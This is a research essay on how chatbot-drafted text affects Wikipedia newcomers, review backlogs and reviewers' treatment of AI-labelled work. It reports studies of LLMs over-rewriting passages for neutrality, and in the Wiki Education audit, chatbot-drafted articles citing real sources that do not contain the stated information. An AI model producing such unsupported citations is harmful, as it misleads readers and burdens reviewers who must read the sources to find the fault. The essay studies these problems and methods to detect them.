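Zhou and colleagues argue that LLMs let newcomers skip the small tasks through which members used to learn. If so, the gap in reception between newcomers and experienced editors should last longer.

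The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that many newcomers come to Wikipedia to create an article and might have started with that even without an LLM. The Signpost's 2018 complaint about people submitting half-finished drafts for others to clean up supports this objection. Without a comparison group of newcomers who did not use chatbots, the interviews can't show how many would have begun with small tasks.

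Newcomers can also learn from chatbots. One newcomer, who called LLMs a "school", asked a chatbot how to start an article and learned that the article would need citations and a subject that met Wikipedia's notability requirement. Such advice covers the written rules better than the tacit ones, but it is more than some newcomers learn before their first article. Newcomers who skip the small tasks can also still learn from other editors' corrections, as did the one who could not tell what to cut.

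An AI tool can bring newcomers into contact with experienced editors. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied WikiVault, an LLM tool that the Korean Wikipedia community built, mainly for translating articles. One newcomer they interviewed had been discussing his mistakes with his mentor, who recommended WikiVault for his translations. Such cases were rare, as only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months and most of them were experienced. The researchers dropped a planned analysis of its effect on newcomers.

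Chatbots have probably increased the number of people who begin with a whole article. It is much less clear that they have prevented most newcomers from starting the way they otherwise would have.

### Can a chatbot supply the missing judgement?

A newcomer who cannot tell whether a sentence is neutral could ask a chatbot to check it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for biased language, one part of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. They used pairs of passages from Wikipedia's history, each made up of a version that an editor had considered biased and the same editor's correction.

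In the first test, three models labelled 300 passages as biased or neutral. Half were biased, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best combination of model and prompt reached 64%, and the average was 58%. Giving the models the text of the policy or ten examples of editors' decisions made no significant difference.

The models relied heavily on loaded words to detect bias. They marked a sentence as biased even though it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. They also differed in strictness. Without examples, GPT-3.5 flagged too many passages, labeling 83% of them biased, while Mistral Medium more often missed biased passages.

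These scores would be easier to interpret if the researchers knew how often a second Wikipedia editor would agree with the first. Each label records one editor's decision, and neutrality is often disputed. Still, the result fits the idea that knowing the written policy is not enough to apply it as editors do.

In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages, and the researchers compared its changes with the editors' corrections:

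| Average per passage, ignoring common words such as "the" | Words removed | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

They summarised the overlap between the two with a pair of measures:

recall = words that both removed / words that the editor removed

precision = words that both removed / words that GPT-4 removed

If an editor removes two words, and GPT-4 removes those two and four others, recall is 100% and precision is 33%. On average, recall was 79% and precision was 37%, so GPT-4 removed most of the words that editors removed, but also many that they kept. In a sentence about a language that few people on Java still use, the editor replaced only the word "unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also replaced the stated reason for the decline with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences".

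With the simpler of two prompting methods, telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%.

The researchers showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, without revealing which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. Their preference was sometimes justified. For example, where a text stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor had changed this to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions said that the clinic "claims to treat" them.

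A newcomer probably judges text more like these crowdworkers than like an experienced editor. If the engineer asks a chatbot to make her paragraph neutral, she will probably like the result and have no reason to expect a reviewer to object. But the reviewer will have many more changed words to check.

The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations ago, so the 64% is a poor guide to what chatbots can do in late 2026. The most capable of the three did best, and current models would probably do considerably better. Song and colleagues still cited the study in October 2026 as evidence that models apply the neutrality policy differently from editors.

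Excessive rewriting may last longer than poor detection. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models learn to write what people in general like, because developers train them on people's ratings, and this may differ from what Wikipedia's editors want. However, newer models may be better at following an instruction to leave the rest of a sentence alone.

### Newcomer status, AI origin or visible quality?

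Software projects provide larger samples for a similar question. Outsiders propose changes to a project's code in "pull requests", which the project's maintainers review and then accept or reject. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people made with AI coding agents. The less experienced half had a 31% lower acceptance rate and received 4.5 times as many review comments per request.

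Since everyone in this sample used AI, AI use alone cannot explain the gap. But the less experienced people also submitted larger changes that touched more files, and the researchers did not control for code quality. Maintainers may have been reacting to the code rather than its author.

Being new may not count against a contributor. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that first-time contributors had about four times the odds of acceptance, after adjusting for other factors, including past success rate, which strongly predicted acceptance. First-time contributors have no past success rate, so their advantage may partly reflect how the statistical model handled the missing value. Even so, the result does not support a simple bias against unfamiliar names.

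AI origin seems to matter separately. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people who review code whether they would accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, first from a human and then from an AI, assuming the automated tests had passed. For all eight kinds, they were less willing to accept the change from an AI. The largest drop was for reorganising code without altering what it does, where the share willing to accept the change fell from 52.3% to 19.7%.

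That drop is an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour without any code to review. When the author was a newcomer, respondents cared more about whether that person took part in the review than about reputation alone.

Visible quality probably explains most of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found between newcomers and experienced editors on Wikipedia. The experienced participants succeeded largely by removing the faults that give AI text away, while at least some of the newcomers left them in. AI origin also matters once reviewers know or suspect it, as the falsely accused veteran and the criticism of an otherwise good article suggest. The March 2026 guideline has probably made AI origin matter more.

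The evidence is weakest for a separate penalty for newcomers. None of the interviews contains a clear case of a reviewer rejecting AI-drafted text because its author was new. Some penalty is still likely, because reviewers in the study of damage flags treated similarly scored edits differently depending on the author's account.

An editor's status could also affect whether reviewers suspect AI use. A reviewer who reads "widely regarded" in an edit from a new account may think of ChatGPT, but may see the same phrase from a familiar colleague as merely lazy. The reviewer would then accuse only the newcomer of using AI.

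### How to separate the three

An experiment could vary all three factors independently. Researchers would prepare short passages, each in a sound version and a version with an unsupported promotional claim. They would show each passage as the work of either a new or an established account, with or without a note that AI had drafted it. Each reviewer would see a passage only once, in a randomly chosen combination of these factors, and decide whether to keep, repair or revert it.

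Because chance alone decides which combination a reviewer sees, simple subtraction gives the effects:

newcomer penalty = revert rate for new accounts − revert rate for established accounts

extra AI penalty for newcomers = (new with note − new without) − (established with note − established without)

The second formula also uses revert rates, and would measure whether reviewers forgive AI use more readily in people they trust. If reviewers reverted 30% of passages from established accounts and 40% from new ones, about 700 judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting whether AI use raises the revert rate by ten percentage points more for new accounts than for established ones would take about four times as many, or 20 judgements from each of 140 reviewers.

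Researchers have used false labels to isolate the effect of AI origin on readers of fiction and other literary texts, with mixed results. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written passages 47.8% of the time under correct labels and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in how people rated short stories labelled as human or AI work. Wikipedia's reviewers have a rule to enforce, so neither result reliably predicts how they would respond.

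In 2009, experienced Wikipedia editors posed as newcomers and created articles to see how patrollers would treat them. One participant, Olaf Davis, reported in Wikipedia's *Newbie treatment at Criteria for speedy deletion/Olaf Davis* (2009) that both of his articles got speedy deletion tags. An administrator declined one deletion request, and the patroller who made the other withdrew it.

The experiment caused a row because the patrollers had not consented, as Skomorokh and Tony1 (2011) recall in *The Huggle Experiment*. In *Discussion report for this week*, Dank, Hiding and Backslash Forwardslash (2009) describe complaints that it was driving people away from patrolling, although one editor said it had inspired him to start. The organiser proposed a pause. Repeating the experiment with deliberately flawed AI text would be even harder to defend, since readers might see the errors before anyone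 removed them.

Researchers could study real edits on Korean Wikipedia without deceiving anyone, because the software automatically tags every edit made with WikiVault. They could compare how reviewers treat tagged edits by newcomers and by experienced editors. But so few newcomers use the tool that the comparison would not yet reveal much, and researchers would still have to grade the edits for quality.

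It is safer to run the experiment on a private copy of Wikipedia, with reviewers who have agreed to take part but don't know which details vary. This design would probably underestimate the newcomer penalty. Study volunteers read every passage they are given, while on Wikipedia an established editor's edit may survive because nobody thought it worth opening.

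## Can volunteers check AI-drafted text as fast as it arrives?

Whether anyone opens an edit depends partly on how many others are waiting. Reviewers of new drafts on English Wikipedia kept up with the inflow at least until late 2025, helped by month-long drives to clear the backlog. The time it takes to check AI-drafted text strains them more than the amount of it, because they often have to read the sources to find its faults.

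### How much new text is AI-drafted?

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. GPTZero is commercial, and its workings are secret. Binoculars, which is open source, measures how surprising a text is to one language model and divides this by how surprising that model's predictions are to a second model. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

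The researchers set both detectors to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people were writing with LLMs. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles. Subtracting the expected 1% of false alarms leaves 4.4%, or about 127 articles.

GPTZero flagged 156 new articles and Binoculars flagged 96; 45 articles were flagged by both. Among the older articles, they flagged 39 and 31, with none in common, so the 45 new articles are very likely to be AI-written. The 4.4% figure is probably too low, since detectors miss some AI text and administrators may have deleted the most obvious cases before the researchers collected their sample.

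Later estimates are much higher. In October 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported estimates from Pangram, another commercial detector, that about 20% of new articles and drafts were AI-written in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Some of the increase since 2024 must come from the change of detector and from counting drafts, many of which never become articles.

The drop in early 2026 probably doesn't mean people were losing interest in chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Wikipedia's new rules may have put some people off, or writers may have become better at hiding AI text from detectors, but two estimates a few months apart are too few to tell.

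These figures are for new pages. The effect on the encyclopedia as a whole is much smaller, because most of its text is older than ChatGPT. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of LLMs on articles at roughly 1% in certain categories.

### The queue for new drafts

If AI were flooding Wikipedia, the flood should be visible at Articles for Creation. A Wikimedia Foundation employee looked for it there. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, gives these totals:

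| Year | Drafts accepted | Drafts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13,088 | 106,242 |
| 2021 | 12,752 | 131,854 |
| 2022 | 10,408 | 119,702 |
| 2023 | 12,377 | 113,947 |
| 2024 | 12,209 | 104,986 |

In the table, deletions fell in both of the first two full years after ChatGPT's release. These deletions include drafts that nobody had edited for six months, so they don't measure how strict reviewers were.

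In 2025, up to October, monthly submissions were about 23% above their earlier average, though they had peaked some months before and were falling again. The number of different drafts rose by only about 13%, so people were also resubmitting each draft more often. One possible reason is that chatbots make it easy to produce a new version after a rejection. Another contributor to the discussion suggested that people resubmit more during backlog drives because reviewers respond sooner.

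Reviewers responded by doing about 25% more reviews, and they accepted about the same share of drafts as before. This counts against the prediction that reviewers reject a larger share as more drafts arrive. Samwalton9-WMF had expected the additional submissions to be worse and to fail more often.

However, the count leaves out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, as often happens to pages that are obviously AI-written. If many of the new drafts were deleted that way, the true acceptance rate fell. The increase in 2025 was also modest, and reviewers might become stricter if submissions doubled.

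Long queues also existed more than a year before ChatGPT. *July 2021 Backlog Drive* (2021), by Wikipedia's WikiProject Articles for creation, records that volunteers started that month with more than 4,000 waiting drafts and cleared them all. They held another drive in June 2025, and the backlog fell below 500. It then grew again, as it had after earlier drives.

The length of the queue can give a misleading idea of how long people wait. The project's *Submissions* page shows between 157 and 292 submissions a day over five days in 2024, an average of about 200. An automatically generated list, Wikipedia's *Pending AfC submissions*, contained 2,494 drafts at some point in 2025. If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, then:

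average wait = drafts waiting / drafts arriving per day

That gives about 12 days. But the invitation to the June 2025 drive, on the project's *Backlog elimination drives* page, described a backlog of more than three months. Both figures can be roughly right because reviewers choose which drafts to review, and they decide easy ones quickly and leave difficult ones waiting.

Some of the drafts that reviewers leave waiting are good. During the November 2023 drive, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to about 31%. Reviewers told Samwalton9-WMF that drives make them more willing to take on long or complex drafts, including good ones that have been waiting. When reviewers are short of time, a good draft may be more likely to wait than to be turned down.

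### Who does the reviewing

For *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC*, Lumino, a digital agency that advises companies on Wikipedia, examined 1,009 drafts from late 2025 that had already passed a quick first check. Reviewers declined 68% and accepted 27%. Lumino tells potential clients that getting an article accepted is difficult, so it has a commercial interest in showing this.

Of the 219 reviewers in the sample, 112 reviewed a single draft. Eleven reviewers together handled about 40% of the drafts. If three of those eleven were away at the same time, reviewing capacity would fall by roughly a tenth. The eleven were slightly stricter than average, accepting 23% of the drafts they reviewed.

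Reviewers raised concerns about AI on 16% of the drafts, counting comments on earlier versions. They eventually accepted thirteen of these drafts, about 8%, compared with roughly 30% of the rest. But they raised AI concerns especially often on drafts about technology businesses, and they accepted only 6% of drafts about technology companies. Many of the flagged drafts would therefore have failed whether or not AI wrote them. The people who submitted the thirteen accepted drafts may also have rewritten them before acceptance.

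### What it takes to check one article

Wiki Education, the nonprofit that supports student editors, brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes running the AI detector Pangram on all 3,078 new articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT, and the share flagged rose from term to term.

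Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, which staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds had a problem that was harder to see, in which plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

If the engineer's chatbot cites a real county history as its source for the year the flood destroyed her bridge, a reviewer has to find the book and read the chapter on the flood to learn that it never mentions the bridge. He then knows that this book doesn't support the year, but the year could still be right.

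About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. That is about 50 minutes per article for each person who did this full time. The staff moved some recent articles back to the authors' private drafting pages, cut others down to a few sentences and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of those proposals. Wiki Education thinks this work took far more time than the authors had spent on the articles.

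Staff did not run the same audit on the unflagged articles, so nobody knows how often students' own writing would have failed it. That failure rate is surely lower than two-thirds, but it isn't zero, because people also misread sources or cite ones that only partly support a sentence.

Pangram's accuracy is less of a worry here, at least for false alarms. Researchers, including Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran it on student edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, and it classified all of them as human. Wiki Education is not a neutral judge, because Pangram gives it the service for free, but this result would be hard to get by chance.

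Newer models still seem to have this fault. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel at which Ross said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually go wrong in matching a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian whose students edit Wikipedia, said he had found unsupported claims in every flagged text he had checked. Both were talking mostly about students' work, and a careful writer with the best model might do better.

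### How a small increase can create a backlog

A fairly small increase in work can turn a manageable review queue into a backlog that reviewers can't clear. In a hypothetical example, 60 reviewers each work an hour a day, for a total of 3,600 minutes. If 300 drafts arrive every day and each takes 10 minutes to review, the reviewers need 3,000 minutes and have 600 to spare.

Now 100 AI-drafted articles a day arrive as well, and these take 15 minutes each because someone has to read the sources:

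work per day = 300 × 10 + 100 × 15 = 4,500 minutes

shortfall = 4,500 − 3,600 = 900 minutes

average time per draft = 4,500 / 400 = 11.25 minutes

growth of the backlog = 900 / 11.25 = 80 drafts a day

The number of drafts has risen by a third, and the work of checking them has risen by half. After 30 days, 2,400 drafts are waiting, about as many as on the 2025 list.

A review drive can clear the backlog of 2,400 drafts, which takes 27,000 minutes to review. If the reviewers double their hours, they have 2,700 minutes a day left after dealing with new arrivals, so they clear the backlog in ten days. When the drive ends, the backlog grows by 80 drafts a day again. Drives work well against an occasional surge, but a permanent shortfall needs more reviewers, fewer drafts or faster decisions.

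In this example, faster decisions would be enough to prevent a backlog. The reviewers had 600 minutes to spare, so they could handle 100 extra drafts if each took six minutes or less. This helps explain the appeal of speedy deletion, since a reviewer can spot a leftover chatbot greeting in seconds.

The example also assumes that reviewers have a fixed amount of time. In 2025 they completed about 25% more reviews, so they either found more time or spent less on each draft. Samwalton9-WMF's figures don't show which. If they spent less time on each draft, the faster reviews may have kept the queue under control but let unsupported sentences through.

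### When is it worth reading a draft?

A reviewer who is short of time has to decide whether a draft deserves a check at all. Suppose p is the chance that the draft is usable, V is the value of a usable draft, and c is the cost of checking it, with V and c both measured in minutes of reviewers' time. Checking is better than rejecting the draft unread only if:

p × V > c

If a usable draft is worth 60 minutes of a reviewer's time and a check takes 15, checking is worthwhile when more than a quarter of such drafts are usable. If fewer are usable, the reviewer would do more good by reading something else. Editors apply similar reasoning when they presumptively remove the past edits of people with a history of AI use.

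A reviewer could also let text through unread, which is roughly what happens to ordinary Wikipedia edits until someone looks at them. To include that choice, suppose that each unusable text does 30 minutes' worth of harm if it stays up. The net value of each choice, in minutes, is then:

| Share of texts that are usable | Accept unread | Check | Reject unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 − 6 = 42 | 48 − 15 = 33 | 0 |
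| 10% | 6 − 27 = −21 | 6 − 15 = −9 | 0 |

In this example, checking everything is the best choice only when 25% to 50% of the text is usable. Above that range, it is best to publish first and correct mistakes as people notice them, and below it, to throw everything away. So a community could move from trusting strangers to rejecting their work unread without changing its values, simply because less of the text it receives is usable.

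However, a reviewer doesn't have to choose between a full check and none. He can look up a single citation and stop if it fails. Suppose this takes 3 minutes and exposes 90% of unusable drafts, which is plausible if nearly every cited sentence in them is unsupported. He then spends another 12 minutes only on the drafts that pass, which are the usable 10% and a tenth of the other 90%:

average cost = 3 + (0.10 + 0.09) × 12 ≈ 5.3 minutes

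The expected benefit is still 6 minutes, so even here checking is slightly better than rejecting the draft unread. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a low success rate alone doesn't justify skipping the check, because the decision also depends on how quickly a reviewer can spot a bad draft.

V should also include any benefit to the author. A mentor's reply raised the share of newcomers who edited an article in the following two weeks by about 1.8 percentage points. If an explained rejection had the same effect, each extra editor would have to be worth about 500 minutes of reviewers' time to make up for the 9 minutes lost on each full check. An extra editor would easily be worth that much if they became a regular, but not if they edited once more and left.

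### Good intentions and unsupported sentences

In *The Rise and Decline*, about 80% of newcomers after 2006 were desirable, whereas fewer than a third of the articles in Wiki Education's audit passed verification. Using these figures for p would seem to justify trusting newcomers and distrusting AI text.

But the 80% figure measures people's intentions, while the audit checked whether sources supported the sentences citing them. Most of the students whose articles failed the audit had probably meant to do the assignment properly, so Halfaker's graders would have called them desirable.

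It is fairer to compare the flagged articles with the golden newcomers, who made up only about 40 of each sample of 100. That is still a better rate than the flagged articles had, especially since an article can pass verification and be unusable for other reasons, but the gap is much smaller than between 80% and a third. Even this comparison is uneven, because a whole article has many more sentences that can be wrong than a newcomer's first few edits.

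Together, the two figures do show that good faith has become a less reliable sign of the text's quality. Before chatbots, a well-meaning beginner's mistakes were mostly limited to what she wrote herself. Now she can, with the same good intentions, submit a page of claims she has never checked against a source.

### Is this different from the growth before 2007?

As Wikipedia grew between 2004 and 2007, it gained reviewers as well as work, because some newcomers stayed and began checking other people's edits. Chatbots let the same number of people submit more text. One user in Brooks and colleagues' sample created three articles on Albanian history in a single day, and the detectors flagged all three. If this becomes common, the amount of text to check can grow without any new reviewers.

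So far, AI's effect on the volume of submissions seems small. A 23% rise is well within what Articles for Creation has coped with before. Chatbots also don't seem to have drawn many existing volunteers away, since earlier studies that Song and colleagues summarise found only small effects on how much people edit Wikipedia.

The effort needed to check each edit has changed more fundamentally. Ross argues that editors can no longer judge how far to trust a stranger by how coherent and knowledgeable the writing seems. Wiki Education found that most of the edits it reverted had looked acceptable at first glance. Huggle helped reviewers deal with the growth of the 2000s by showing them edits faster, which worked because they could recognise most vandalism in a second or two. That doesn't help when they have to read a book chapter to find the fault.

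Some AI text is still easy to recognise. Brooks and colleagues found that most of the 45 articles flagged by both detectors already carried a warning from editors or bots. Eight promoted a business or website, including one about an English estate that, according to the moderator who deleted the page, was "coincidentally up for sale". Others were well organised, had seemingly good citations, and seemed to come from people who knew a lot about fungi or snakes. The researchers didn't compare these citations with the text, so it is unclear how many of the articles would have passed Wiki Education's check.

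People could always misrepresent a source, but they had to write the paragraph themselves, and that effort limited how much of this text they produced. Editors rarely needed to do the laborious work of checking text against its source, but AI has made it necessary much more often.

Software may eventually make this checking easier too. Ellia Lebleu of AI Cleanup told IEEE Spectrum that another volunteer had built an AI tool to compare claims with their sources. Lebleu added that the tool makes mistakes, 林 reports. Such a tool could still help by picking out the citation most likely to fail, so that a reviewer can read that one first, even if it isn't reliable enough to reject text by itself. If it did this consistently, it would reduce the advantage that chatbots now give writers over reviewers.

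### Making the writer do the checking

Wiki Education has also reduced the work by intervening before the text reaches an article. Since the second half of 2025, its software has run participants' edits through Pangram almost as they make them, including early exercises such as choosing and evaluating an article. If Pangram flags their text, they get an automatic email explaining why they shouldn't paste in a chatbot's output.

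In the second half of 2025, Pangram raised 1,406 alerts, only 314 of them for live articles. Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that autumn, and 5% of them had an alert for a live article. It had expected about 25%, based on the trend in earlier terms. Some participants removed their own text after getting an alert email.

The 25% is an extrapolation. It is also uncertain how much of the difference the warning emails made, because there was no group of students who got no warnings and Wiki Education introduced new training at the same time. Some students may have learned to disguise AI text instead of giving it up, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses.

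The improvement lasted into 2026. In its mid-year update, Wiki Education reports that the flagged share of the content students add had fallen since spring 2025 to just above 10%. This is higher than the 5% mainly because it is a share of content rather than of people. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises.

When flagged text does reach an article, staff remove it and ask the author to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. If the author can do this, the text can go back. This lowers c in the inequality above, because the reviewer only has to compare each claim with a quotation. It also gives the author a reason to read the source, which they may not have read before. In a new exercise, students check passages that earlier participants wrote with AI, which uses some of the backlog as training material.

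Wiki Education can insist on this because it has paid staff and its students have instructors, many of whom supported the approach. In an end-of-term survey, 87% of the responding instructors who had received alerts found them useful. A volunteer reviewer could ask the engineer for the same quotations, but the engineer has no grade at stake and might leave instead. She might also ask the chatbot to find the quotations, and the reviewer would then have to check those too.

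## What changes when reviewers know or suspect that AI wrote the text?

Reviewers who want to check AI-drafted text more closely first have to identify it. They can recognise a newcomer from her list of contributions, which shows how recently she registered and how few edits she has made. But a page history doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph, so reviewers have to guess unless the contributor mentions it or software adds a tag.

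If a reviewer guesses wrong about whether AI wrote the text, his explanation will be wrong too. If he tells a retired engineer to write her own sentences about a bridge when she already has, she learns only that he doesn't believe her. If she did paste them in from a chatbot and he asks only for a better source, she may pass his request to the chatbot.

Editors of Korean Wikipedia can often tell that an edit involved AI, because software automatically tags edits made with WikiVault, the LLM tool that Song and colleagues studied.

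### Tagged translations on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, according to one editor the researchers interviewed. Its editors translate many articles from English, which is slow partly because links, citations and formatting differ between editions. WikiVault does much of this work automatically. It can also draft new articles, but translation accounted for about 99% of its use.

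WikiVault's developers expected controversy. They released the tool in spring 2025 without announcing the project beforehand, because one of them thought that a debate about AI before anyone could try the tool would be "exhausting and unproductive". Editors have to switch WikiVault on in their preferences, which is meant to stop people from creating large numbers of articles for others to clean up. Wikimedia Korea, which funded the project, asked for the tag so that others could trace the edits.

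The 55 people who used WikiVault in its first ten months made up about 0.1% of everyone who edited Korean Wikipedia. They created 7,607 articles with it, an average of about 138 each. These articles were 11.1% of all new pages, and WikiVault edits supplied 27.0% of all the text added. Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool.

Some editors checked WikiVault's output much more carefully than others. One compared the English original, WikiVault's version and a Google translation before deciding what to change. Another usually published the translation immediately and put it on a personal list to review later.

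Korean editors already kept a list of translations that nobody had reviewed. They made a separate list for WikiVault's articles and formed a team to work through it, but one administrator told the researchers that 3,366 translations were still unreviewed.

On 23 February 2026, after a public discussion, the community limited how many times a day each person could use WikiVault. The editor who proposed the limit valued the tool and feared that the backlog would otherwise lead to "a more extreme proposal to ban AI altogether".

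English Wikipedia's reviewers dealt with the growth of the 2000s partly by rejecting more of what newcomers wrote. The Korean community instead slowed down the people producing the text. It could do this because the text came through a single tool with few users, most of them experienced editors.

### Did the tag make editors remove more?

To see what happened to the new articles, Song and colleagues paired 4,360 of them with articles that people had created without WikiVault. The two articles in each pair came from the same week and broad topic, and English Wikipedia already had articles on both subjects or neither. When several articles qualified as a match, the researchers picked one at random.

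In the week it was created, a WikiVault article was 13.6 percentage points more likely than its match to have some text removed (95% confidence interval: 11.8 to 15.5). The gap shrank to 2.0 points the following week and stayed below one point after that.

The tag did not necessarily cause this gap. Suppose a veteran uses WikiVault to translate a long English article about a Canadian river. Its match could be three sentences about a Scottish lake that a beginner wrote in Korean that week. Besides the tag, the articles differ in LLM use, translation, length and the author's experience. The matching controls for none of these, so the comparison can't show which difference led to the removals.

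The differences between WikiVault articles and their matches could affect removals in opposite directions. WikiVault articles were 68% longer at creation, which gave editors more text to find fault with, and translations can include details that Korean readers don't need. But veterans' work usually needs less correction, which should have made removals rarer.

The figure also doesn't show who removed the text. Translators who publish first and tidy up later remove text from their own articles, and Song and colleagues do not say that they excluded such edits. Their results for older articles suggest that this could matter a lot. They matched 1,767 existing articles that received a first WikiVault edit with similar articles that did not, this time also matching on length, readership and recent editing. In the week of that edit, the WikiVault articles were 56 percentage points more likely than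 the matched articles to have text removed.

Other editors are unlikely to have intervened in more than half of these articles within days. The translators probably did much of the removal themselves, as they replaced old text or corrected the new. The gap was 5.4 points the week after and was no longer statistically significant by the fourth week.

Most of what WikiVault added to the new articles seems to have stayed, whoever removed the rest. Twelve weeks after creation, the new articles were still 65% longer than the articles they were matched with.

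Researchers could control for translation and editor experience by comparing articles that the same editors translated with WikiVault and with Wikimedia's older translation tool. But only the WikiVault articles would have the LLM's wording and the tag, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two. To measure the effect of the tag alone, Korean Wikipedia would have to hide it from reviewers on a randomly chosen half of WikiVault's articles.

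### Machine-written descriptions in the Android app

Human and machine writing are easier to compare when the text is only a few words long, as in the short descriptions that appear in Wikipedia's search results. Yukon's is "Territory of Canada". *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of Descartes, a language model that predates ChatGPT. The app offered editors two suggestions from the model and told them that both were machine-written. Editors could publish a suggestion, change it or write their own description. In a month and a half, 256 editors published 2,125 machine-written descriptions.

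Volunteers who edit Wikipedia in 12 languages then graded a sample from 1 to 5. Machine suggestions that editors had accepted averaged 4.1, and human descriptions averaged 4.2. The graders also said which descriptions they would revert or rewrite:

| Description | Would revert | Would rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Machine suggestion that an editor accepted | 2.3% | 25.0% |
| Editor's own, with a suggestion available | 5.7% | 38.4% |
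| Editor's own, with no suggestion available | 15.0% | 25.8% |

These figures make Descartes look better than it was, because the graders saw only suggestions that an editor had already chosen and sometimes improved. In the sessions the researchers could analyse in detail, editors accepted only 38% of the suggestions, though they never looked at some of the rest. The people and articles may also have differed between the three groups. For example, editors with fewer than 50 edits got no suggestions for biographies of living people.

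Šakota and colleagues do not say whether the graders knew which descriptions were machine-written. If the graders knew, the similar grades would suggest that experienced volunteers can judge such text on its merits. Otherwise, the grades show only that the accepted suggestions were about as good as human descriptions.

During the trial, other editors reverted only 20 (about 1%) of the machine-written descriptions. That is encouraging, but reviewers can check a few words at a glance, and the descriptions have no citations that might fail to support them.

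The trial gives clearer evidence about editors' experience. Suggestions accepted by editors with fewer than 50 edits averaged 3.6, compared with 4.4 for those accepted by editors with more than 50. Both groups used the same model, so the experienced editors were probably better at choosing and correcting its suggestions. The project team recommended that English Wikipedia offer the feature only to people with at least 50 edits.

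### The same work under a different label

Among experiments that change only the label, those closest to Wikipedia's situation come from software companies. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, it randomly varied the author's apparent seniority (junior or very senior) and whether a note said the author had used AI.

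The AI note made no detectable difference. Its estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The senior title raised the author's rating by 0.18 and the code's by 0.15. There was no sign that the AI note hurt junior authors more than senior ones.

Professional reviewers rated identical code lower when its author had a junior title, which makes a penalty for newcomers on Wikipedia more plausible. But the titles were far apart in rank, and a junior engineer at Microsoft is less of a stranger to reviewers than someone with a new Wikipedia account. The experiment also measured ratings rather than decisions to accept or reject the code.

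The result for AI is less likely to apply to Wikipedia, mainly because 98% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. Some may also have missed the note, which was part of a short message describing the code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Butler and colleagues also cite 13 experiments on other kinds of work in which people trusted someone less for admitting to using AI, even if only for proofreading.

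Experienced reviewers may still be less willing to accept AI-written text. Rahman and colleagues found that code reviewers were more reluctant to accept AI-generated changes, and found no evidence that this reluctance depended on how long they had been reviewing.

On English Wikipedia, an experiment that used ordinary article text could not separate reviewers' obedience to the guideline on LLM use from their dislike of AI. Translations would work better because the guideline permits LLM translations under certain conditions. If reviewers rejected the same translation more often when they thought an LLM had produced it, the guideline alone could not explain the difference.

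Researchers should also vary how much of the work the label attributes to AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) did this with 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changing only each paper's statement about AI use. Six AI reviewers showed no evidence of a penalty when the statement described AI assistance, but some of them penalised papers when it described work by AI agents. These results are weak evidence about human reviewers, though people could plausibly draw the same distinction.

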